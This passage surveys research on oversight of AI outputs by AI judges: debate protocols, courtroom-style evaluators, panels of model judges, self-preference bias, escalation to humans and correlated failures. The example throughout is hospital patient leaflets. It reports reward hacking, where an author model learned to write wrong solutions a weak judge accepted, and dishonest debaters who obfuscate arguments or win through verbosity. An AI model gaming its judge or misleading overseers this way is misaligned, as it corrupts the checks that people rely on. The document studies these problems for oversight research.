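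Irving and colleagues draw an analogy with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who reads one side's proof can settle problems in the class NP, where every "yes" has a proof short enough to check. If the same judge watches two perfect players argue, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which most mathematicians believe is much larger. PSPACE includes questions such as whether the first player can force a win in certain board games. A full proof would have to cover every possible reply, but in a debate the opponent picks one reply and the judge follows only that line. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect only a tiny part of the transcript, a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

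Real models and judges are far from perfect, so the idea had to be tested in experiments. In the first, Irving and colleagues had two agents compete to convince an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels.

### The experiments of 2024

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked a judge to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that only the debaters could read. The debaters, two copies of one model, argued for opposite answers over three rounds. Software marked each quotation that matched the story, and the researchers told the judge to trust only marked quotations. For comparison, they also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half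 the time, and the judge asks it questions.

| What the judge had | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters were also more useful to judges. When Khan and colleagues selected the most convincing of several draft arguments, AI judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, where nobody answers a misleading argument. When human judges got a debate wrong, the debater defending the correct answer had most often argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

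These results depended on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the quotations, a debater on the wrong side could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell. AI judges that could read the story themselves got 92.5% right, well above the accuracy reached through debate.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, then tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. On most of them, the judge could see everything the debaters could, so the debaters' only possible advantage was greater ability. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but when the judge and debaters had the same information, it did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. On the text-only tasks of this kind, debate helped one mid-strength judge, GPT-3.5,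 and made no significant difference to another. It lowered the accuracy of the weakest judge and of a judge that ran on the same model as the debaters.

On tasks with a hidden article, judges did best when they were allowed to read it. For the hospital, this suggests giving the judge the patient's record before adding any debaters.

Consultancy was a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues point out, because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. They therefore also looked at cases where the consultant, or one of the debaters, argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges mostly accepted the consultant's choice even when it was wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, they rejected many more wrong choices, but also somewhat more right ones. That trade-off may suit medical leaflets, because a missed error may cause a bleed, whereas a false alarm takes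 a pharmacist a few minutes to check.

### Arguments too tangled to check

Debate has a weakness that more skilful debaters might make worse. A dishonest debater can break a simple question into many difficult claims, at least one of which is false. The honest opponent may know that the argument is flawed but be unable to find the flaw, so the judge sees a detailed case that nobody has refuted. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it emerged in experimental debates.

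Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing who has to find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, the prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, only gives each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice then chooses a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim, and the process repeats until it reaches something a person can judge. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that neither of them can find it, Bob can give low probabilities to many subclaims, and Alice can't reliably pick out one that is unreasonable. She then loses, and Bob needs an amount of computation comparable to hers.

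This protects the judge, but an honest Alice can also lose, because Bob's doubts may defeat a correct argument that depends on every step being almost certain. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and the July 2026 revision corrects the error. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds, on average over questions, even for unstable arguments.

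*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the rules and strengthens the guarantee, so that honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. In its example, Alice claims that most of the published papers in a field support an assumption, and lists two thirds of them as doing so. If she is wrong about the majority, at most half support it, so at least one sixth of all the papers are wrongly on her list. If Bob checks one paper from the list at random, he has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 chance of catching an error. If Alice instead lists 50 papers out of 99, a single false entry would overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The new rules let Bob win by showing that her argument is this sensitive to error.

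Checking a paper may itself require a debate, in which case the chances of catching a lie at each level are multiplied together. With three levels, Bob catches a lie with a probability of at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions would catch it 95% of the time. With 99 subclaims at each level, checking everything would mean checking almost a million claims at the bottom.

The argument for a leaflet may not be so sturdy. If a draft is safe only when all forty of its statements are right, one false statement makes it unsafe, and checking one at random has a one in forty chance of finding it. An attacker who recognises the ibuprofen error doesn't need to pick at random. The theory matters for errors that nobody can spot directly, and among those it helps most when the conclusion rests on plenty of overlapping evidence.

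### What the 2026 experiments add

Debate's mixed record when the judge can see everything may have a fairly simple explanation. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, where they could check every answer. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. Compared with hearing the proposer alone, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models, and made no difference in the other two. (The score averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.)

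In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a hospital could easily check both conditions before setting up a debate. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. The critic was also free to agree with the proposer, so these results fit the courtroom model poorly.

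*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the incentive argument, because its critic earned a reward for winning. The researchers trained one model both to write solutions to mathematics problems, as the author, and to criticise them, as the critic. A weaker judge then voted eight times. If six votes favoured the author, the author's reward was 0.75 and the critic's 0.25. In a comparison run without a critic, the author learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a failure called reward hacking.

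With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The author's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the training used the true answers. The two-point gain from the critic is small, but staying near the peak matters more, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when to stop training. In this setting at least, a critic rewarded for finding faults kept finding them while the author was learning to hide them.

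People seem to benefit from debates too, though from a low starting point. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human decisions about little-known scientific and technical developments. They arranged the groups so that about half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read the arguments and chose again. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

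A coin toss would score 50%, so these judges were still wrong very often. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Among AI judges without an assigned prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85% to 79%, although that fall could have been due to chance.

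### Unequal sides, and facts that neither side raises

Critics of adversarial trials often object that the richer party can hire better lawyers and more experts. Designers of AI debates can avoid the crudest form of this imbalance by using the same model on both sides and giving each the same number of words. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the debater with the correct answer had an advantage, which grew as debaters became more skilful. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found a similar advantage on other tasks, but it did not clearly grow with skill.

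But equal ability doesn't guarantee an even contest. In early runs of the 2026 training experiment, the same model played both parts, yet the critic soon won almost every debate by writing at great length, which the judge mistook for quality. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance, but they also cut detail that might have helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to exploit the judge unless someone restrains them. A hospital could check for this problem by planting faults in half of its test leaflets. If the attacker then won nine debates in ten, something other than the planted faults would be deciding many of them.

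A fact that both sides have reason to leave out is harder to deal with. Conflicting interests bring a fact to light only if they conflict over that fact. Suppose the hospital asks whether the leaflet warns the patient clearly enough about St John's wort. The front page's mention of depression helps the defender because it makes the warning more specific. The attacker wants to show that the warning is weak, and gains nothing by pointing out that visitors can read the diagnosis. Two capable advocates could argue for many rounds without either mentioning privacy. If the advocates are copies of one model, they may also share a gap in their knowledge, and the judge then doesn't hear the missing fact even though neither side is hiding it.

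Letting the judge question the debaters may not solve this problem. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were no more accurate when they could do so, and a judge is unlikely to ask about something that nobody has given them reason to suspect. It may help more to give the judge independent access to the record, as in an inquisitorial trial, or to have somebody else review the leaflet without an assigned side.

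### Evaluators modelled on a courtroom

Several systems for scoring AI-written text borrow roles from a trial, though they often drop the neutral judge. *DEBATE* (Kim, Kim and Yoon, 2024) uses three AI agents. The Scorer rates a text. The Critic, acting as devil's advocate, receives the task and the score and is told to criticise the score as much as possible if it seems inaccurate. The Commander passes messages between them and keeps a record. The exchange ends when the Critic reports no issue or the agents reach a limit on rounds. The Scorer's last score stands, so the agent being criticised decides whether the criticism changes the result.

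Kim and colleagues compared this with an otherwise identical system whose critic had neutral instructions. When both used GPT-4 to rate summaries, the devil's advocate version had an average rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, where 1 would mean the same ranking. The neutral version reached 0.51, slightly below the 0.53 of G-Eval, a method with a single judge. On summaries, a second agent helped only when it was told to be harsh. Results improved up to four rounds and dipped at the fifth. This comparison doesn't test whether an assigned objection works as well as a sincere one, and argument between AI judges can strengthen their biases.

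CourtEval, described in Yu's review, comes closer to a trial because it adds a defender. The critic goes first, so the defender can concentrate on whatever the critic has found, which resembles the sequential search that Beniers and colleagues recommend. But the grader has already given a score before weighing the two arguments, so it is reconsidering its own verdict, which a trial judge doesn't normally do. Yu reports that CourtEval did significantly better than earlier methods on the same two collections of summaries and dialogues that Kim and colleagues used.

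| Procedure | Who argues for the output or answer | Who argues against | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate in Khan and colleagues | A debater who can read the story | A debater who can read the story | A separate judge who sees the arguments but not the story |
| Proposer and critic in Elasky and colleagues | The model that wrote the answer | A critic who sees the answer and may agree with it | A separate, weaker judge who sees the problem, the answer and the arguments |
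| DEBATE | Nobody has this role | A critic who sees the task and the score | The scorer, after reading the criticism |
| CourtEval | A defender who answers the critic | A critic who challenges the first score | The grader who gave the first score |

*Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents as judge, plaintiff and defendant to simulate the trials of 100 real Chinese civil cases, from the opening of the hearing to judgment. Another model scores the result against the real court's judgment. Compared with a judge that wrote its judgment directly from the facts, the simulated trial raised the total score from 5.11 to 5.19 with one judge model, 4.68 to 5.03 with another, and 4.98 to 5.31 with a third. The clearest gains were in deciding who was liable and for how much of the loss. The simulated judge could also search a library of statutes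 and use summaries of earlier stages, so the arguments may account for only part of these modest improvements.

### Two sides of one question

A debate and a stakeholder panel both use critics who disagree, but only the debaters disagree about the answer to one question. At most one debater can be right, whereas the clinician, the patient and the privacy officer answer different questions and can all be right. A judge who picked a winner among those three would discard valid complaints, just as a majority vote would.

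A judge should also treat an objection differently in the two designs. If the privacy officer, who usually approves leaflets, objects to this one, the objection is itself a sign that something is wrong. An attacker must always object, so the judge has to rely entirely on the content of the objection. Debate therefore depends heavily on evidence that the judge can check.

Someone also has to choose the question before a debate. "Is this leaflet safe?" leaves out privacy. "Should the hospital send this leaflet?" covers every concern, but the judge would then have to weigh a bleed against an embarrassing disclosure, which is not a matter of comparing evidence. A hospital could let stakeholders raise the questions and hold debates only on those that depend on disputed facts. For the warfarin leaflet, it would hold a debate about whether ibuprofen is safe, but not about whether the patient finds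 a sentence confusing, because it can ask the patient.

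## The case for different models, and the case for one strong reviewer

If all the critics on a panel use one model, and that model never learned that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin, they may all miss the error in the leaflet, whatever their roles or sides. Supporters of the third position therefore prioritize using different models over assigning different roles. Supporters of the fourth doubt that extra critics add much, and would rather use the best available reviewer and send its uncertain cases to people.

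### Self-preference

One reason to use a different model is that a model may judge its own work poorly. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over texts by other models or people. A model can favour its own text without self-recognition, which is the ability to tell its own texts from others.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answer first may be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates legitimate self-preference, where the model's own answer is better, from harmful self-preference, where it is worse. Much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate. But when strong models answered incorrectly, they were more likely than weak models to prefer their own answer. Writing out a long chain of reasoning before judging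 reduced this harmful preference.

Uncertainty can also look like self-preference, since a judge that couldn't solve a problem may not know how to mark anyone's answer to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allowed for this by comparing judges with stand-ins of matched ability. The measured self-preference then fell by almost 99% on a set of mathematics problems, but seven of eleven models still favoured themselves significantly on a broad multiple-choice test.

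Self-preference also varies between models. Of the 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own outputs, nine were biased against them, and three showed no measurable bias either way. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a more consistent pattern with medical answers. It compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the rank outside judges gave the same answer, and every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. This included the Qwen model, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the writer's identity removed only about 8% of the bias, so the hospital could not solve the problem by deleting the model's name from the draft.

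Judges also favor answers from other models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers from the same four families, 9,312 times in all, with no judge marking its own text. Qwen's answers were the strongest, and the Qwen judge could have preferred them for that reason alone, so the researchers held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three. Yi's answers won 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both judges therefore favored their own family by 7.6 percentage points, although the Yi judge's 49.7% would look impartial on its own.

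The lift ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points across the four families. Familiarity may explain much of it. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, per word fragment, and the family effect shrank by 61% once Awuni and colleagues accounted for this. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, newer commercial judges from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families were also modestly more lenient towards their own family's responses.

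All this is a good reason to include a reviewer from outside the model family that wrote the leaflet, but it doesn't yet justify a panel, because a single judge from another developer would be enough.

### The Panel of LLM Evaluators

The idea of a panel of different models comes largely from *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). At the time, most developers who wanted an AI judge used GPT-4. Verga and colleagues replaced it with three smaller models from separate families: Command R from Cohere (where the researchers worked), Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic, and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. They called this a Panel of LLM Evaluators, or PoLL.

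The panel members judged each output without conferring. On five sets of factual questions, they marked answers right or wrong against a reference answer, and the panel took the most common verdict. On the sixth dataset, a collection of hard requests to chatbots, they scored responses from 1 to 5, and the panel took the average, because three judges using a five-point scale often have no majority.

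The table shows each judge's agreement with human markers as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Questions | GPT-4 | Best panel member alone | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA, one search | 0.830 | 0.873 (Haiku) | 0.867 |
| HotpotQA, several searches | not reported | 0.886 (Command R) | 0.871 |
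| Bamboogle | not reported | 0.898 (Haiku) | 0.896 |

On the chatbot requests, the panel's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.88 for the panel's best members. The panel also showed less favouritism. GPT-4 had ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while human voters ranked it fourth. The three small models together cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo.

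The panel clearly outperformed GPT-4, but GPT-4 did oddly poorly here. Every panel member outperformed it on Natural Questions. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using outside knowledge when it only had to check whether an answer contained the reference. When they told it not to overthink, its kappa rose from 0.627 to 0.725. That was still below the panel's 0.763 with the standard prompt, but above the panel's 0.699 with GPT-4's prompt.

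The panel did little or no better than its best member. Its advantage was consistency. Haiku led on some sets and Command R on others, while the panel was always near the top. Verga and colleagues didn't try three votes from a single small model, so their results can't show how much of the panel's benefit came from mixing model families. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's later comparison of mixed and single-model groups is better evidence on that point.

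### Song's test of a second model

A reviewer of a leaflet has to find faults, whereas Verga and colleagues' judges marked answers right or wrong. Song (2026) tested a task closer to the reviewer's in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each, including a false fact, an inconsistency and a missing feature, making 150 in all.

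Song compared ten ways of reviewing these texts, with 90 sessions for each. In four, Claude reviewed its own work: in the original conversation, in a second pass through that conversation, as a sub-agent that saw the original request, or in a fresh session that saw only the finished text. In the other six, the reviewer was GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the original request. Software then matched the reported faults to the planted ones.

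Among single reviews, the outside models had no clear advantage. Song scored each review with F1, which combines the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its reports that matched a planted error. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3% and Claude in a fresh session scored 28.6%, but the difference was not significant. Gemini Flash scored 24.0%, below the 27.1% Claude scored when reviewing its own work in the original conversation. The only method significantly worse than a fresh session was having Claude go over its work a second time in the same conversation.

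The case for mixing models rests on comparing pairs of reviews. One fresh-session Claude review found 56 of the 150 planted errors, and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh-session Claude reviews together found 64, or 42.7%. The 14-point gap was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 22.

This gap has two possible explanations. GPT-5.4 may have noticed errors that Claude tends to miss because the two developers trained their models differently. Or GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer of these texts, since its single review matched as many errors as both Claude reviews combined. Replacing a weaker reviewer with a stronger one should raise the total even if both learned from the same data.

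Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews helps to separate these explanations, because the second pair keeps the stronger reviewer without mixing models. On the 29 texts where every session worked, the GPT-5.4 pair matched 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair matched 82. The difference is 4.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to 10.3, which is consistent with either a worthwhile benefit from mixing or none. A fuller test would have GPT-5.4 write half of the texts. If the benefit comes from using a different model, Claude should be the more valuable second reviewer on those texts.

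Overlap between reviewers doesn't settle whether different models are better either. Two Claude sessions shared on average 52% of the errors that either had found, Claude and GPT-5.4 shared 46%, and Claude and Gemini Flash shared about 37%. But Flash found the fewest errors, which would lower its overlap with any reviewer. If the first Claude review and the GPT-5.4 review had been fully independent, together they should have matched about 64% of the errors (0.373 + 0.427 − 0.373 × 0.427), but they matched 57%.

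The data also have weaknesses, most of which Song points out. The mixed pairs ranged from 44.7% to 56.7% across runs and the Claude pairs from 30.0% to 42.7%, so the headline figures are the highest in each range. The matching software compared keywords with Korean text, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main run were in English, so the software may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. Fewer than a third of the faults that either reviewer reported matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been real, but a hospital that adds a second reviewer also gets that reviewer's false alarms. Nearly a tenth of the outside models' false alarms seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge, typically a claim that some tool or feature didn't exist.

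### Why one good reviewer may be better

Adding weaker judges to a strong one can make the result worse. Suppose one judge is right about 90% of leaflets and two others are each right about 70%, all independently. The majority is right if the strong judge is right and at least one other agrees, which has probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.3²) = 0.819. It is also right if the strong judge is wrong and both others are right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.049. The total is 86.8%, so the hospital would do better to use the strong judge alone. The weaker judges would each have to be right more than 75% of the time for a simple majority to beat the strong judge. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they would have to be even more accurate.

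Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) may have encountered something like this in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*. They worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no criteria for how a chatbot should respond to a user with psychosis. One is whether the response validates the user's delusion, and another is whether it fails to suggest professional help. Two people applied the criteria to 64 responses, agreeing with a kappa of 0.80, and then resolved their disagreements. Against this consensus, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.75, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56. A majority vote of the three scored 0.74. The difference from Gemini alone is too small to matter, but the hospital would have paid for two extra judges without improving the score.

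One outlying judge can distort an average more than a vote. In *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), three models scored 3,000 chatbot messages from mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 9.7% of the replies to users in crisis as failures, while Claude marked 30.8%. Gemini also gave messages from its own model family an average of 4.14 out of 5, while the other two judges gave the same messages 3.16. If the three judges are weighted equally, a third of this leniency carries into the final score, though robust ways of pooling scores can limit the effect of one outlier. Only one psychologist, who had helped design the scale, provided the human comparison, so the study shows more about how the judges differ than about which is right.

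Cost is a weaker argument than it may seem. In tests reported in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 cost about $12 per 1,000 judgments. Three such judges would cost a hospital about $360 to review 10,000 leaflets of similar length, far less than the pharmacists' time. A developer who needs millions of judgments for each new version of a model has more reason to care about cost, but might prefer Verga and colleagues' panel of small models, which cost less than the single judge it replaced.

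Responsibility matters more to a hospital. With one reviewer, someone can publish its error rates, decide which mistakes are tolerable and name the pharmacist who handles the cases it can't settle. When two of three models pass a dangerous leaflet, it is harder to tell what went wrong or what to change. But a single reviewer only works if it can tell which cases to hand over to the pharmacist.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

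Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, worked out how to do this with a guarantee. Their judge gives a verdict on each case along with a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence reaches a threshold λ, the verdict stands, and if not, the judge abstains. The user chooses an acceptable rate of disagreement with people, α, and the method looks for a λ such that

P(the verdict agrees with people, given confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

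Finding the threshold requires a sample of cases that people have already judged. The search starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step. Each step involves counting how often the confident verdicts disagreed with people and calculating an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, to allow for luck in the sample. The search stops before that limit exceeds α. Suppose α is 10%, and people disagreed with 5 of the 100 verdicts above some threshold. The true rate is then below about 9% with 90% confidence, so the threshold passes. With 7 disagreements, the limit would be over 11%, and the threshold would fail although the observed rate was 7%.

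The guarantee holds for any judge, but one with poor confidence estimates will abstain very often. GPT-4 overestimated how often people would agree with it. Jung and colleagues got better estimates by running the same model several times, each time with examples of a different annotator's choices, and measuring how far the runs agreed. This roughly halved the error in GPT-4's confidence. In one of the tests, examples whose choices were random gave most of the same improvement, so much of the benefit may have come from averaging over varied prompts.

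They then put judges in a sequence. Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model, judged each case first. Cases where its confidence was low went to GPT-3.5, and those still unresolved went to GPT-4. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement and 500 labelled cases, the sequence met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials, and GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the judgments. However, 37% of the cases got no verdict, and a hospital would have to give those to people.

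People also found the cases where the judges abstained harder. On average, 82% of annotators sided with the majority on them, compared with 90% on the rest. Sending these cases to people is a sensible use of their time, but one pharmacist's opinion won't necessarily settle a case on which pharmacists disagree. The guarantee also treats all disagreements alike. If people would disagree with up to 10% of the confident verdicts, the method doesn't prevent the dangerous leaflets from being among them.

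Li and colleagues tested a newer version with two judges. JEV, a commercial service that returns probabilities but no text, judged the easy cases, and GPT-6 judged the rest. On 1,610 pairs of responses, this was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On two harder sets of problems, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy, but JEV had to pass 74% of cases to GPT-6, so the saving was only a quarter of the cost. The confidence scores were least useful on ordinary prose with no reference text, where every language model tested was barely more accurate than chance but still had high confidence scores. A patient leaflet is ordinary prose, so the hospital should give its reviewer the record and current prescribing information before relying on the reviewer's confidence scores.

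### How much human checking a judge can save

Even a hospital that trusts its reviewer will want to know what share of its leaflets are safe. It could have the AI judge read 10,000 leaflets, have pharmacists check 200 of them, and use those 200 to correct the judge's pass rate. If the judge passes 95% of the checked leaflets and the pharmacists pass 91%, the judge's rate is 4 percentage points too high on that sample. If the judge passes 94% of all the leaflets, the corrected estimate is 94 − 4 = 90%.

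Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, even with such corrections, an AI judge can multiply the value of each human label by at most 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. If the judge is right no more often than the system it judges, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the factor is at most two. The pharmacists' 200 checks are then worth at most 400, however many leaflets the judge reads.

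A judge's rate of agreement with experts is a poor guide to how far below this limit the judge falls. Suppose 95% of leaflets are safe. A judge that passes everything agrees with the pharmacists 95% of the time but provides no information. Another judge that catches every unsafe leaflet but wrongly fails one in nineteen safe ones has the same agreement rate, and it makes each label worth 1.9 labels.

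In experiments with a multiple-choice test and a chatbot benchmark, the factor was below two almost everywhere, and often much lower. The main exception was a strong judge marking a much weaker model. The proof allows for this, since a judge that makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the system could multiply the value of labels by up to ten. Judging may be that much easier than writing for some tasks. The limit assumes that the hospital picks the 200 leaflets at random, and it applies to a system's average quality, so a judge could still catch the ibuprofen error in a particular leaflet.

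Dorner and colleagues' result is awkward for both positions because it applies to any imperfect evaluator, including a panel's majority vote. They also warn that abstaining can distort comparisons. If a hospital compares two leaflet systems and the judge abstains mostly on the bad leaflets from one, that system will look better than it is.

### Choosing which judges to call

The choice between one judge and several can differ by task. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) start with human-labelled cases and an empty panel. They add whichever judge most improves predictions of the human labels, given the judges already chosen, and stop when no addition improves them by more than a small threshold. They then repeat the search within particular kinds of case. A judge that adds nothing new is a copy, even if it has a different name or developer. A judge that helps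 everywhere is a complement, and one that helps only with certain cases is a specialist, which the system uses only for those cases.

| Task | Best single judge | All judges | Selected judges | Judges called on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the reasoning in hard arithmetic problems | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 2.9 |
| Spotting unsafe responses | 83.5% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 2.3 |
| Judging which response follows instructions better | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.5 |
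| Predicting people's preferences between chatbots | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1.0 |
| Checking competition mathematics | 91.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 1.7 |

The figures are shares of correct verdicts, and they give some support to each position. One judge was enough for predicting preferences, the whole panel did best on competition mathematics, and a small selection of judges did best on the other three. Zhu and colleagues also trained a formula to weigh all the judges' outputs. It usually gave better probability estimates than the selection did, but using it required calling every judge each time.

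For the hospital, a specialist might be a critic with a database of drug interactions. The system would call this critic only when the record lists another medicine or a herbal remedy. This resembles a stakeholder role, except that the critic gets the role only if it performs well on labelled cases. The system must also be able to tell which leaflets need the specialist before calling it. Here it can tell from the record.

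### Finding out which judge is best

Supporters of panels can reasonably argue against the fourth position that nobody knows which judge is best until people have labelled enough cases to test them. Reese and colleagues could say that we know Gemini matched the jury only because two people made 448 judgments each. Without those labels, someone who picked one of the three judges at random would have had an expected kappa of 0.66, well below the jury's 0.74, while using the jury would have avoided the risk of picking Kimi.

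A model's good record on other tasks is not much of a substitute for testing it on the task at hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best judge of responses to psychosis, while its smaller relative Gemini 2.5 Flash was the lenient outlier in Keeman and Keeman's mental-health conversations. In Verga and colleagues' tests, the model with the strongest general reputation came last on Natural Questions.

The testing may not take much work. Li and colleagues found that choosing a threshold cautiously with about 100 local labels cut the chance of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%. A hospital could label 100 leaflets in a few days, but would have to repeat the work whenever it changed the judge or the system that writes the leaflets.

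But 100 ordinary leaflets are likely to contain too few rare, dangerous errors to measure well how often a reviewer catches them. If only five leaflets contain one and the judge catches all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of such errors (at 95% confidence, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05). To choose a reviewer for safety, the hospital would have to plant dangerous errors in many more leaflets. It would need to run the same test before relying on a panel.

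## Do AI critics make the same mistakes?

A panel of different models is worth running only if the models tend to fail on different leaflets. Engineers face the same issue with N-version programming, a precaution for software that must not fail, such as the programs that move an airliner's wing flaps. Separate teams write the same program, and the system runs every version and uses the majority's output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, independently of the others, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

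### Programs that failed together

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

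Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. At these failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight programs failed together. Using students from two universities didn't help much, because the shared faults appeared at both.

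Some of the causes were gaps in understanding. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but can cause errors when a computer rounds the numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but other students handled only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places. They also suggest that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. Something similar could happen with AI critics if each developer corrects the mistakes specific to its own model and overlooks the ones that every model makes.

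Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, complained that some of them had described it inaccurately. Forty years after the experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated it with AI coding agents in place of students. They tested 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 produced a program that passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 that would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. The task involved finding the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs found the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Programs written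 by different agents and in different languages made this mistake.

Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But one program caused more than half of all the failures, so most of the improvement came from outvoting it. More than half of the single programs never failed, so voting would have been unnecessary for anyone who could identify them.

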